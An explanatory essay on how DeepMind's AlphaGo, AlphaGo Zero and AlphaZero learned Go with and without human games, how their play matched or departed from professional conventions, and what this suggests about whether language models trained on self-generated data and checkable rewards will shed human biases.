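# AlphaGo Zero's departure from human play, and whether language models will shed human biases the same way

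## How the three programs were trained and where human games entered

DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, developed the game-playing programs AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero between 2015 and 2018. AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then from self-play, meaning games against itself. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned from self-play alone and became stronger than AlphaGo. Some conventions of human play disappeared from their games, but many others reappeared without any human examples.

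Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also begin by imitating people, because they learn from text that people wrote. They may pick up human cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from a stated norm of reasoning or choice. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Developers increasingly train these models on text that models produce and on rewards that a machine can check. Researchers disagree about whether this will make human biases fade, as some human conventions did in Go. How far the comparison holds depends partly on what each program took from human games, and at which step of its training.

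Go is a two-player board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. Players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones don't move, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, with White given some extra points for moving second. The rules are short, but the number of possible games is enormous. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. No computer can follow every continuation to the end, so a program has to limit how many moves it examines and how far ahead it looks.

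All the DeepMind programs use the same basic parts. A policy network is a neural network that gives each legal move a probability, so that the program can concentrate on a few candidates. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so that the program doesn't have to play the game out. Monte Carlo tree search, or tree search for short, looks ahead along sampled lines of play, called simulations, guided by the policy and value estimates. A move's prior is the probability the policy network gives it before any search. A human prior is the set of starting preferences a system gets from being trained to imitate people.

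### AlphaGo: imitation, then self-play

AlphaGo's training began with only imitation of human play. Silver and colleagues took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played by strong amateurs (6 to 9 dan) on KGS, an online Go server. For each position, they adjusted the policy network to raise the probability of the move the human had played. This step did not take winning into account, so human mistakes counted as correct answers. After about three weeks of training, the most accurate network gave its highest probability to the human move in 57.0% of the positions held back for testing, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

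AlphaGo played its matches with a faster network that predicted 55.4% of human moves and took about 5 milliseconds per position. The 57.0% came from averaging predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds. When the team put the slower network into the search, it won only 5% of its games against the match version, because it left time for fewer simulations. The team also trained a rollout policy, a much cruder policy for playing games out at high speed, on 8 million positions from human games on another server, Tygem. It predicted 24.2% of human moves and took 2 microseconds for each.

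The second step was self-play. The team copied the policy network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, since varied opponents keep a network from adapting too closely to any one of them. The only reward came at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made the moves of won games more probable and the moves of lost games less so. It took one day and used 10,000 batches of 128 games. Without search, the refined network won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated people.

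For the third step, training the value network, human games were a poor source of data. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, and the network memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore generated 30 million new positions, each from a separate self-play game, and the gap almost vanished (0.226 and 0.234). Human play still influenced these games. The human-imitating network chose the moves up to a randomly drawn point, the program then played one random legal move, and the self-play network played the rest. The value network thus learned largely from positions that followed human-like openings.

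The last part was the search, which AlphaGo runs during play. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, always choosing the move with the best combination of average evaluation so far and a bonus that depends on the prior. When a simulation reaches a new position, the policy network supplies priors for the moves there. The value network evaluates the position, the rollout policy quickly plays the game to the end, and AlphaGo gives the two results equal weight. The combined result updates the average of every move along the path. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

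Silver and colleagues had two policy networks that could supply the priors, and they used the one that imitated humans. It worked better in the search than the self-play network, although it was clearly the weaker player. They suggest this was "presumably" because people choose a diverse set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning (training by reward) optimises for the single best one. For evaluation, however, a value function derived from the self-play network did better than one derived from the human-imitating network.

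Human games therefore shaped AlphaGo's search priors, its rollout policy, the starting weights of its self-play network and the openings in its value network's data. The programmers also added some Go knowledge of their own through the input features, one of which marks whether a ladder (a chase that can run across the whole board) ends in capture.

### AlphaGo Zero: search results as the teacher

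Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, took the human games out altogether. AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs, a list of move probabilities **p** and a value *v* between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). It therefore does the work of both the policy network and the value network. The network started from random weights, so the first games were random play. Training then repeated a loop:

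1. The program plays against itself and runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The share of visits that each move receives gives the search probabilities **π**. For the first 30 moves the program draws its move in proportion to the visits, which keeps the games varied, and after that it plays the most visited move.
2. At the end of the game the rules determine the winner. Every position receives a label *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
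3. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities **p** come closer to the search probabilities **π**, and its value *v* closer to the result *z*.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The better network then generates the next 25,000 games.

The loop works because a search usually selects much stronger moves than the network does by itself. The network learns to give immediately the answer that took 1,600 simulations to find, which gives the next search better priors and evaluations. AlphaGo used search only to play, but AlphaGo Zero also uses it to produce training targets, replacing the human moves that were the targets in AlphaGo's first training step.

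The quantity that training minimises is

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

None of the formula's three terms uses human moves. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. If the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player then loses, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term penalises a difference between the network's probabilities and those of the search. If 80% of the search's visits went to a move that the network had given a probability of only 10%, that move contributes −0.8 × log 0.1, or about 1.84. The contribution falls to about 0.18 once the network also gives the move 80%. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small to prevent overfitting, and its constant *c* is only 0.0001.

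A loop like this can get stuck, because the search never visits a move that the network rates as hopeless, so a mistaken rating is never corrected. Silver and colleagues therefore added random noise to the priors at the position where the program is about to move. Three quarters of each prior comes from the network and one quarter from the noise. The program may then try any legal move, but the search can still reject the bad ones.

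The team ran the loop twice. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, and the second, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million.

The phrase "without human knowledge" needs some qualification, because the paper lists Go knowledge that the program still used. The program had the exact rules, including which moves are legal and when a game ends. It used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a formal version of the rules that gives a definite score even when the borders between territories are still open. The network's structure matched the grid of the board. Training and search used the fact that the rules stay the same if the board is rotated or mirrored, or if the colours are swapped (apart from White's compensation). The general design of the network came from image recognition, and an automatic procedure tuned the search settings. None of this indicates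 which legal moves are good. Earlier programs excluded moves that fill in a player's own eyes, the enclosed points that keep a group of stones alive, but AlphaGo Zero did not.

AlphaGo Master came between AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, and beat leading professionals online in January 2017. It used the same network architecture, self-play algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with imitation of human games. Comparing the two is the nearest thing to a test of how starting from human games affects a program. The test is imperfect because Master also kept the older program's handcrafted input features and rollouts, so a difference between Master and Zero could come from the human games, the features or the rollouts.

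### AlphaZero: the same loop for other games

AlphaZero applies the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) removed the parts that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning, but chess games can end in a draw, so AlphaZero estimates the expected outcome. It does not use rotations and reflections of the board, since a chess pawn only moves forward. It also drops the test against the previous best network and updates one network continually. The settings are the same for all three games, except for the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for how fast the network learns. Each game had its own network, which again started from random weights.

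*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports 800 simulations per move during training and lists the remaining domain knowledge. Besides the rules and the board grid, the list includes the typical number of legal moves in each game, which sets the noise, and the typical length of a game, which sets the point at which an unfinished game of chess or shogi counts as a draw. Both figures describe the size of a game rather than how to play it.

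| Program | Start of training | What the policy network learned from next | Handcrafted features and rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Imitation of human moves | Results of self-play games (the search kept the human-imitating network) | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | Imitation of human moves | Search results from self-play | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | Random weights | Search results from self-play | No |
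| AlphaZero | Random weights | Search results from self-play | No |

### How a prior steers the search

The rule for choosing moves inside the search shows how much the starting probabilities matter. In every simulation the program takes the move with the highest sum of *Q*, the average evaluation of that move so far, and the bonus

*U* = *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *P* is the move's prior, *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and *n* is the number of those that tried this move. The constant *c*, which is unrelated to the *c* in the training formula, sets how much the search explores. AlphaGo used a value of 5. A move's bonus grows slowly while the program tries other moves from the position, and shrinks each time the program tries that move.

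If *c* = 1 and *N* = 1,600, a move that the program has not yet tried gets a bonus of 40*P*, because the square root of 1,600 is 40. The bonus is 0.4 for a prior of 1% and 0.004 for a prior of 0.01%. Evaluations run from −1 to +1, so the first bonus is large and the second is negligible.

Suppose the favourite move has an average evaluation of 0.1, a slight advantage. In AlphaGo Zero, an untried move starts with *Q* = 0. Ignoring the favourite's own bonus, which is small after many visits, the untried move gets its first simulation when *P*√*N* exceeds 0.1. This takes about 100 simulations for a move with a prior of 1%, but about a million for a move with a prior of 0.01%, and a search of 1,600 simulations ends long before that. A prior 100 times smaller requires 10,000 times as much search. The move's quality has no effect at this stage because the program has not evaluated it yet.

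When a player is behind, however, the program searches more widely. If the favourite move averages −0.1, an untried move with *Q* = 0 looks better than any the program has examined, so the search soon tries every untried move. A low prior therefore restricts the search most in positions where the usual move already seems good enough, which are also where a convention is hardest to displace.

The same arithmetic lends some support to the guess about why human-like priors suited AlphaGo, but doesn't prove it. If a network gives one move a probability of 99.9% and splits the rest evenly among ten alternatives, each gets 0.01%, and the search will probably never test them. If the network gives each alternative 1%, the search tries all of them early on. A weaker player with broader preferences can therefore guide a search better than a stronger player with narrower ones.

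Noise changes the outcome for the moves that receive it. AlphaGo Zero draws the noise from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities that add up to one, set so that most of the weight falls on a few moves. If the 0.01% move receives a tenth of the noise, its prior rises to about 2.5%, and the search first tries it after about 16 simulations. The noise applies only to the current board position, and the network's priors for all later positions in the search are unchanged.

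The program may also try a good move and fail to recognise it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the open-source program KataGo, describes informal tests in which the search tried a good move because of the noise, then abandoned it after a negative first evaluation. KataGo therefore runs a minimum number of simulations on moves it tries because of the noise. Most of these moves are bad, so KataGo later removes the extra simulations from the training targets to keep the network from learning to predict bad moves.

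Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, express the influence of the prior in a single formula. They show that the visits in an AlphaZero search approximate the distribution over moves **y** that maximises

**q**·**y** − λ KL(**P**, **y**)

The first term is the average evaluation of the moves under **y**. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior, where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty's weight is λ = *c*√*N* / (*A* + *N*), where *A* is the number of available moves. This weight becomes small in a long search. With *c* = 1 and the 362 options in Go (361 points and a pass), λ is about 0.020 after 1,600 simulations and about 0.0025 after 160,000. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the same solution in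 another way, as the distribution at which evaluation plus bonus is equal for every move.

In this solution each move's share equals its prior multiplied by a factor that rises with its evaluation. Two moves with the same evaluation have the same factor, so the search returns them in the same proportion as the prior. Apart from noise and chance, training on search results should therefore wear down habits that lose games but put no such pressure on harmless ones. A program that started from human games could keep harmless human preferences for a long time, while one with a random start would have to acquire its own.

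Grill and colleagues also point out that the network learns from visit counts, which the search improves only for moves it has sampled at least once. AlphaZero works well when it runs many simulations relative to the number of possible moves, and much less well when it runs few.

### The stages of language model training

Most of these steps have counterparts in language model training. Language models usually learn to imitate people first and learn from rewards later, like AlphaGo Master but unlike AlphaGo Zero. Developers combine and repeat the later stages in different ways.

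In the first stage, pretraining, a language model reads a very large collection of documents, most of them written by people, and learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. Training raises the probability of what the writer wrote next, just as AlphaGo's first step raised the probability of the move the player had made. Training rewards accuracy only where it helps predict the text, so the model also learns errors that people often write down. The model at this point, before any further training, is called a base model. Its probabilities are the human prior from which the later stages start. Most developers next train it on examples of good answers, which is also a form of imitation.

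The next stage uses rewards. A preference reward comes from human ratings, or from a model that has learned to predict them. Typically, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning makes the answers it scores highly more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Because this stage rewards human approval, the reward can carry any bias the raters share.

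A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check, such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. It is the closest equivalent to the result *z* in Go because no one's opinion affects the individual score, although people still choose the problems and write the tests. The main difference is that the rules of Go give a result for every finished game, whereas most of what people ask of a language model, such as career advice or a fair summary of a dispute, has no comparable check.

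Self-generated data is training text that a model wrote, often filtered by a check or a judge. For example, a model may produce many solutions to a problem, and developers then train the same model or a newer one on the correct solutions. This resembles the way AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches, but AlphaGo Zero's first games came from random weights, while the first self-generated texts normally come from a pretrained model. The filter can only select among answers that this model is likely enough to write.

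## How much AlphaGo Zero agreed with human players

AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, so it found any move it shared with professionals on its own. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues measured how often its moves matched those of professionals. For comparison, they trained a second network only on human games.

### Predicting professional moves

Move agreement measures the share of positions in which a network's most probable move is the one the human played. The test positions came from professional games on the website GoKifu.

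The human-trained network, or imitator, had the same design as the AlphaGo Zero network from the three-day run, with 20 blocks of layers. It trained for three days on amateur games from KGS, the server that had also supplied AlphaGo's training games. The imitator also learned to predict the winner, but the team gave that part of the training only a hundredth of the usual weight because earlier networks had memorised results. It matched 60.4% of the moves in amateur games outside its training set, more than any network in earlier published work.

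| Network | Training | Agreement with professional moves | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator, 20 blocks | 3 days on amateur games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% | 0.180 |

In a position with 250 legal moves, a random choice would match the professional's move 0.4% of the time. The imitator matched it 54.3% of the time and the AlphaGo Zero network of the same design 49.0%, a difference of about one position in nineteen.

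The stronger program's 40-block network, from the longer run, agreed with professionals in 51.3% of positions, more than the 20-block network did. The likeliest reason is that professionals often play the best move, and a better network finds it more often. However, the two runs differed in both network depth and training time, and the table has no 40-block network after three days or 20-block network after 40 days. A deeper network may simply reproduce the search's choices more accurately. The imitator still agreed with professionals more often, by 3.0 points at 54.3%, but it was not a 40-block network, and one of that size might have done better.

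Silver and colleagues pointed out that the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training, although it matched fewer professional moves. They took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play". The percentages alone only weakly support this. A difference of one position in nineteen could reflect a new strategy if those positions decide games, or just unimportant choices if they don't. An average over all positions can't distinguish the two.

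### What the percentage leaves out

Move agreement describes the network's first choice before any search, but in matches AlphaGo Zero used search to choose its moves. Search made the 40-block network much stronger, raising its rating from 3,055 to 5,185 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Search must therefore have changed many of its moves. Silver and colleagues give no agreement figure for the moves chosen after search, which could have been closer to professional play or further from it.

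The measure also counts only the network's top move. If the network gives one move 41% and another 40%, and the professional plays the second, the position counts as a disagreement, just as it would if the network had given the professional's move 0.01%. A Go position often has several moves of about equal value, so some disagreements will be between equally good moves.

Other disagreements come from a difference in aims. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, while people often try to win by as many points as they can. In a 2017 online Q&A, a player asked David Silver, the project's lead researcher, about moves that looked plainly bad to professionals. Silver replied that they were bad only for someone trying to maximise the score, and asked whether a move that loses points but secures the win is really a mistake. A program that is comfortably ahead can therefore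 choose a different move from a human player even if it evaluates the position the same way.

Rules can have the same effect. AlphaGo always played with 7.5 points of compensation for White. In the same session, a player asked about a famous move from 1846, when White received no compensation. Fan Hui, the European Go champion who was working with DeepMind, thought AlphaGo would very possibly play a different sequence, because compensation changes the game completely. AlphaGo Zero's network received no information about compensation, so it couldn't adjust to games with a different amount. How much this lowered its agreement with human players depends on how many of the GoKifu games had different compensation.

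All of these effects make the network's judgement look less human than it was, but moves that are close to forced have the opposite effect. Go has many of these, such as a reply that saves a large group from capture, and any competent player finds them. They raise every network's score and make the positions where there was a real choice count for less in the total. A breakdown by stage of the game would help, but the paper gives only the overall percentages.

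The second is that the test positions all come from human games. After each move, the test continues with what the human played, so it never includes the positions that the program's own choices would have led to. A player who differs from professionals only once in the first ten moves may spend the rest of the game in positions that professionals rarely reach. Two players can therefore agree on most moves in a fixed set of positions and still play games that look quite different.

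The 54.3% is also an imperfect standard for human-like play because the imitator learned from amateur games. It matched 60.4% of moves in amateur games but only 54.3% in professional ones. If it had learned from professional games, it might have matched professionals more often, and the gap to AlphaGo Zero would then be wider than 5.3 points. We also can't tell from these totals how similar the two networks were to each other. Both could have matched the professional's move in as many as 49% of positions or as few as 3.3%. The true overlap is surely nearer the top of that range, because many moves are obvious, but the paper doesn't report it.

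### Predicting who won

Silver and colleagues also tested how well each network forecast the winners of the professional games. As in training, they squared the difference between the network's value *v* and the result *z*. They then divided by four, so that the error runs from 0 to 1:

error = (*z* − *v*)² / 4

A network that rated every position as even (*v* = 0) would have an error of 0.25. The imitator's error was 0.207, which is 17% lower. The two AlphaGo Zero networks had errors of 0.177 and 0.180, which are 29% and 28% lower than 0.25. No network could get close to zero error, because an even game is still undecided after a few moves and players sometimes lose from winning positions.

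One sentence in the manuscript states the reverse, that the imitator "was better at predicting the outcome of human professional games", but the manuscript's table shows that the imitator had the higher error. The word "outcome" is probably a slip, because the next sentence is about predicting moves, which the imitator did do better.

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, so its value estimates who would win if it played both sides from a given position. A professional may miss the winning moves that AlphaGo Zero would find, which makes it more striking that the self-taught networks predicted human results better than a network trained on human results. Such misses may also explain why the stronger 40-block network did slightly worse than the 20-block one, although a difference of 0.003 is too small to support much explanation.

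Unfamiliarity with positions from human games is unlikely to be the main reason AlphaGo Zero matched human moves less often. If it were, AlphaGo Zero should also have misjudged who was ahead in those positions, but it judged them fairly well. This isn't enough to conclude that self-play teaches better judgement than human games do. The imitator's training put very little weight on predicting the winner, and its examples were amateur games, in which a later blunder can easily lose a good position. The imitator might have done better with professional games and a different weighting.

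### Match results and ratings

The team tested AlphaGo Zero in matches against its predecessors, including AlphaGo Fan, which defeated Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee, which defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours, the two played a match under the conditions of the Lee Sedol games, with two hours of thinking time each, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It used four TPUs, Google's processors for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

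This result is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the programs also differed in many other ways. In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same two million self-play games and gave each of them AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of layers with AlphaGo Zero's added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Because the training games were the same, none of this improvement came from removing human examples. Merging the networks also slightly lowered the agreement with professional moves. A program can therefore become stronger and agree less with professionals for reasons unrelated to whether it has seen human games.

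The ratings come from a tournament in which every program had five seconds per move. AlphaGo Zero took part in its 40-day version.

| Program | Elo rating | Points below AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | – |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 327 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 1,446 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 2,041 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | 2,130 |

A rating gap translates into an expected score. If one player is *d* points ahead of another, the usual formula is

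expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 points gives 76%, close to the 75% that Silver and colleagues state. The 327 points between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master give 87%. (The manuscript prints the formula with the constant *e* in place of 10. That version would give only 62% for 200 points and 69% for 327, so it doesn't fit the authors' own example.)

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master also played 100 games in which each program had two hours per game, and AlphaGo Zero won 89–11. A player with an 87% chance of winning each of 100 independent games would typically win between 84 and 90, so the result fits the ratings well, even though the programs had much more time.

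Both results have a weakness, however, because the opponents were other versions of AlphaGo. David Silver cautioned in the question-and-answer session that self-play makes AlphaGo especially good at beating weaker versions of itself. The team included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when it computed the ratings, to keep them from being unrealistically high. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master therefore may not be the same against an unrelated opponent. Silver also said that AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee a three-stone handicap and win, and that AlphaGo Lee could do the same against AlphaGo Fan, but he warned against applying these results to games with people.

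Silver and colleagues report in their preprint on chess and shogi that AlphaZero later beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40, a score that corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points. The match does not show that AlphaZero was stronger than the 40-day version, which beat AlphaGo Master.

### AlphaGo Master as a test of human data

AlphaGo Master started from human games, but it also used handcrafted features and rollouts, so its 89–11 loss to AlphaGo Zero can't be attributed to the human games alone. Rollouts take up time during a search and can give misleading results, and Silver said the team had corrected AlphaGo's persistent misjudgements by "using less knowledge". If he was right, some of AlphaGo Zero's lead may come from dropping the features and rollouts.

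Network size and training time are further possible causes. AlphaGo Zero had a 20-block and a 40-block version, and the paper doesn't specify AlphaGo Master's depth or how long it trained. In its 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero took about three weeks to match AlphaGo Master. If the team had stopped the run and compared the two programs at two weeks, AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, would have been stronger.

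It is also unclear how much human influence remained in AlphaGo Master. Andy Okun reported from the 2017 Future of Go summit in Wuzhen, China, that Silver told the audience both of AlphaGo Master's networks had learned from AlphaGo's own games. The program could still have started by imitating humans, if human games set only the starting weights and all later training used self-play. In that case, the human influence on its final play could have been small.

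The 100 games may also not have been independent. A commentary in the AGA E-Journal (2017), the American Go Association's newsletter, argued that the games would have been much more valuable if AlphaGo Master had been allowed to vary its moves. A program that always answers an opening the same way can repeat one bad line many times. If that happened here, the uncertainty around 89% is wider than calculated above.

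The imitator allows a cleaner comparison, but only between imitation and self-play. It had the same design and inputs as the three-day AlphaGo Zero. Learning from human games gave it a head start, but AlphaGo Zero passed it within a day. The imitator never went on to play against itself, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a human start. To do that, the team would have had to put the imitator's weights into AlphaGo Zero's training loop, run it as long as AlphaGo Zero, and compare the strength and move agreement of the two results. The paper does not include that experiment, nor any agreement figure for AlphaGo Master. After watching a few games, Mok Jin-seok, the director of South Korea's national Go team, had the impression that AlphaGo Zero played more like a human than earlier versions did. His impression is weak evidence, but it runs against the assumption that removing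 human games must make play less human.

### Replications

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero's code, which Silver called "a prohibitively intricate codebase", so other groups rebuilt the method from the paper. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes three of these efforts. Facebook's ELF OpenGo trained for two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors and beat professional players. Leela Zero relied on volunteers who donated computing time. KataGo changed the method in several ways and reached superhuman strength much faster. *Learning to Play* (2026) adds PhoenixGo, which the Chinese company Tencent based on AlphaGo Zero's architecture.

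These programs confirm that the method works outside DeepMind, but the comparisons between them cover only strength and computation. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, for example, KataGo won 246 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo under one set of conditions, a lead of about 81 Elo points. KataGo had also learned about 50 times as efficiently, by an estimate based on the number of network evaluations. These results don't show whether a second self-taught program would also match about half of professional moves. The 49.0% and 51.3% come from one run each, so they don't show how much the figure varies between runs.

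The replications would suit such a test. The same program can run Leela Zero's and ELF OpenGo's networks, and PhoenixGo comes with a trained network. A researcher could give them all the same positions from professional games and also measure how often they agree with one another. High agreement would suggest that self-play leads to the same moves whatever the random start. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would not count as separate cases, though, because Leela Zero trained partly on games from stronger ELF OpenGo networks.

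### What AlphaGo Zero learned first

The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned the game can also be compared with how people learn it. Silver and colleagues published self-play games from three stages of the three-day run. After three hours, the program concentrated on capturing stones and neglected almost everything else, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its play took account of territory, influence over open areas, and which groups of stones could survive. After 70 hours, it played a balanced game with several battles at once, including a complicated ko (a fight over a position that would repeat if the rules allowed it), and White won by half a point. During training it also found corner sequences that professionals use, although it later played some variants of its own more often.

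AlphaGo Zero can't have copied its early focus on captures from people. Captures directly affect the score, and they are probably the easiest way to win against an opponent who plays almost at random. Human beginners face the same situation as an untrained network, so it isn't surprising that both focus on captures first.

Ladders are the exception, because people learn them among their first lessons and AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training, which Silver and colleagues call surprising. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a stone, the defender extends to escape, and the attacker threatens again, making a zigzag of stones across the board. If the chase reaches the edge, the defender loses the stones. If it runs into another of the defender's stones, the defender usually escapes and the attacker is left with a weak position. A player who can read a ladder sees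 the result in advance and stops. David Silver recalled that AlphaGo Zero sometimes played ladders out across the whole board even when its grasp of the rest of the game was already sophisticated.

The paper doesn't explain why, but the program's search method suggests a reason. A person can trace a ladder by eye because every step repeats the last. AlphaGo Zero's search adds only one new position with each simulation, and a ladder across the board can last 50 moves or more. Reaching the end of such a ladder therefore takes at least 50 of the search's 1,600 simulations, all along the same line, and a half-trained network is unlikely to favour that line over the alternatives. The network could learn to predict the result without search, but it would have to relate stones on opposite sides of the board, and a single distant stone can reverse the result. The original AlphaGo avoided the problem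 because it received information about ladders as an input.

AlphaGo Zero eventually learned ladders. According to Silver, the fully trained program correctly read every ladder that mattered in the games DeepMind analysed.

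## Go conventions the programs dropped and what human players did next

Move agreement shows how often AlphaGo Zero differed from professionals, but not whose moves were better. A human convention was an error only if following it made a player more likely to lose, and only then has a program that abandons it lost a bias. If the old and new moves are equally good, the program has only changed its style. A program can also depart from human play by making its own mistakes.

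To tell these cases apart, researchers use a strong Go program, or engine, to evaluate both moves. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, define the cost of a human move as

Δ = *V*(position after the engine's move) − *V*(position after the human's move)

where *V* is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the engine's move leaves a 52% chance and the human's move 49%, the human move cost three percentage points. They applied this measure to 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played between 2014 and 2020. The average cost was 3.49 points, but the median was only 1.68, and a quarter of the moves cost 0.39 points or less. Many disagreements between a professional and an engine therefore hardly affect the result, while a minority of expensive moves accounts for much of the total loss.

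### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, in the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played its best-known move, the 37th of the game, as Black. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players normally make this move on the fourth line from the edge, against a stone on the third. AlphaGo made it on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth. Players traditionally objected to this because it lets the opponent take territory along the fourth line, which they considered worth more than the influence the attacker gains towards the centre.

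Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the match, called the move "creative" and "unique". An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, found it rare and intriguing, but he also admired Lee's reply and thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. Lee said he never felt ahead. Professionals said AlphaGo's stranger moves in that game looked like mistakes at first but later made sense as parts of a plan for the whole board.

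The AlphaGo that played this move had learned from human games, and AlphaGo Zero did not appear until the following year, so removing human data can't explain the move. But the version that played Lee relied more on self-play than the one that beat Fan Hui. Silver and colleagues trained its value network on the results of fast games that the whole program played against itself, and repeated this several times. A program can evidently start from human examples and still choose a move that few people would consider, if its search and evaluation favour that move strongly enough.

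It is harder to establish whether move 37 corrected a human error. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) used KataGo to evaluate every position of the game. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning rose most at move 50, not at move 37. Lee played White and made the even-numbered moves, so the rise at move 50 probably reflects a mistake by him.

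The lack of a jump at move 37 isn't evidence against the move either. An engine's estimate already assumes good play from both sides, so even an excellent move usually leaves it about the same. To judge the move, we would need to compare the estimate after move 37 with the estimate after the move a professional would have played there. If the professional's move scored several points lower, AlphaGo corrected an error; if the two scored about the same, it found a surprising alternative. The graph of the actual game can't show which is true, because it includes only the moves the players made.

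### The early 3-3 invasion

A common way to claim a corner is to put a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from each edge. The opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point and usually live there with a small territory. In exchange, the first player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Teachers used to advise delaying this invasion, because a wall is worth most early in the game, when the area in front of it is still empty.

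AlphaGo Master, which also started from human games, invaded at the 3-3 point early in some of its online games, and the move then spread among professionals. Strong players usually attribute this to a change in the sequence that follows, in which the invader leaves out a second-line exchange that used to complete the opponent's wall. This lets the invader play elsewhere sooner and leaves weaknesses in the wall to attack later.

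Players were taught that an early corner invasion was bad, and they habitually chose other moves. The belief may have been false even if the habit didn't lose them games. Suppose the invasion and a conventional approach from outside the corner both leave a 50% chance of winning. A player who always chose the approach would have been wrong about the invasion but lost no games because of it. Avoiding the invasion hurt a player's chances only in positions where it was clearly better than every other move the player considered. The invasion's popularity today can't show how common those positions were.

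### AlphaGo Zero's joseki timeline

A joseki is a standard sequence of corner moves that players consider fair to both sides. Silver and colleagues recorded when five joseki common in professional play first appeared during AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run, and which corner sequence the program played most often at different stages.

All five human joseki appeared during the run. The team labelled them the pincer 3-3 point, the knight's move pincer, the attach and draw back, the 5-3 point press and the small avalanche. A first appearance shows that the program played the sequence at least once in training, not that the program rated it highly. The frequencies were also low. The scale on one joseki's graph ends at 0.4%, and the scales on the other four end at 0.04% or less.

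The program's favourite sequences changed as it trained:

| Training time | Corner sequence played most often | Relation to human play |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | A weak corner move | A poor move by human standards |
| 47 hours | The 3-3 invasion | Also common among professionals |
| Later | A new variation | Previously unknown |

AlphaGo Zero's weak move at 10 hours departed from human convention because the program didn't yet play well. The move was probably at the 1-1 point, the outermost intersection of the corner, since one of the favoured sequences has that label and the point is almost worthless in an opening. A departure from human play therefore doesn't always show that a program has lost a human bias.

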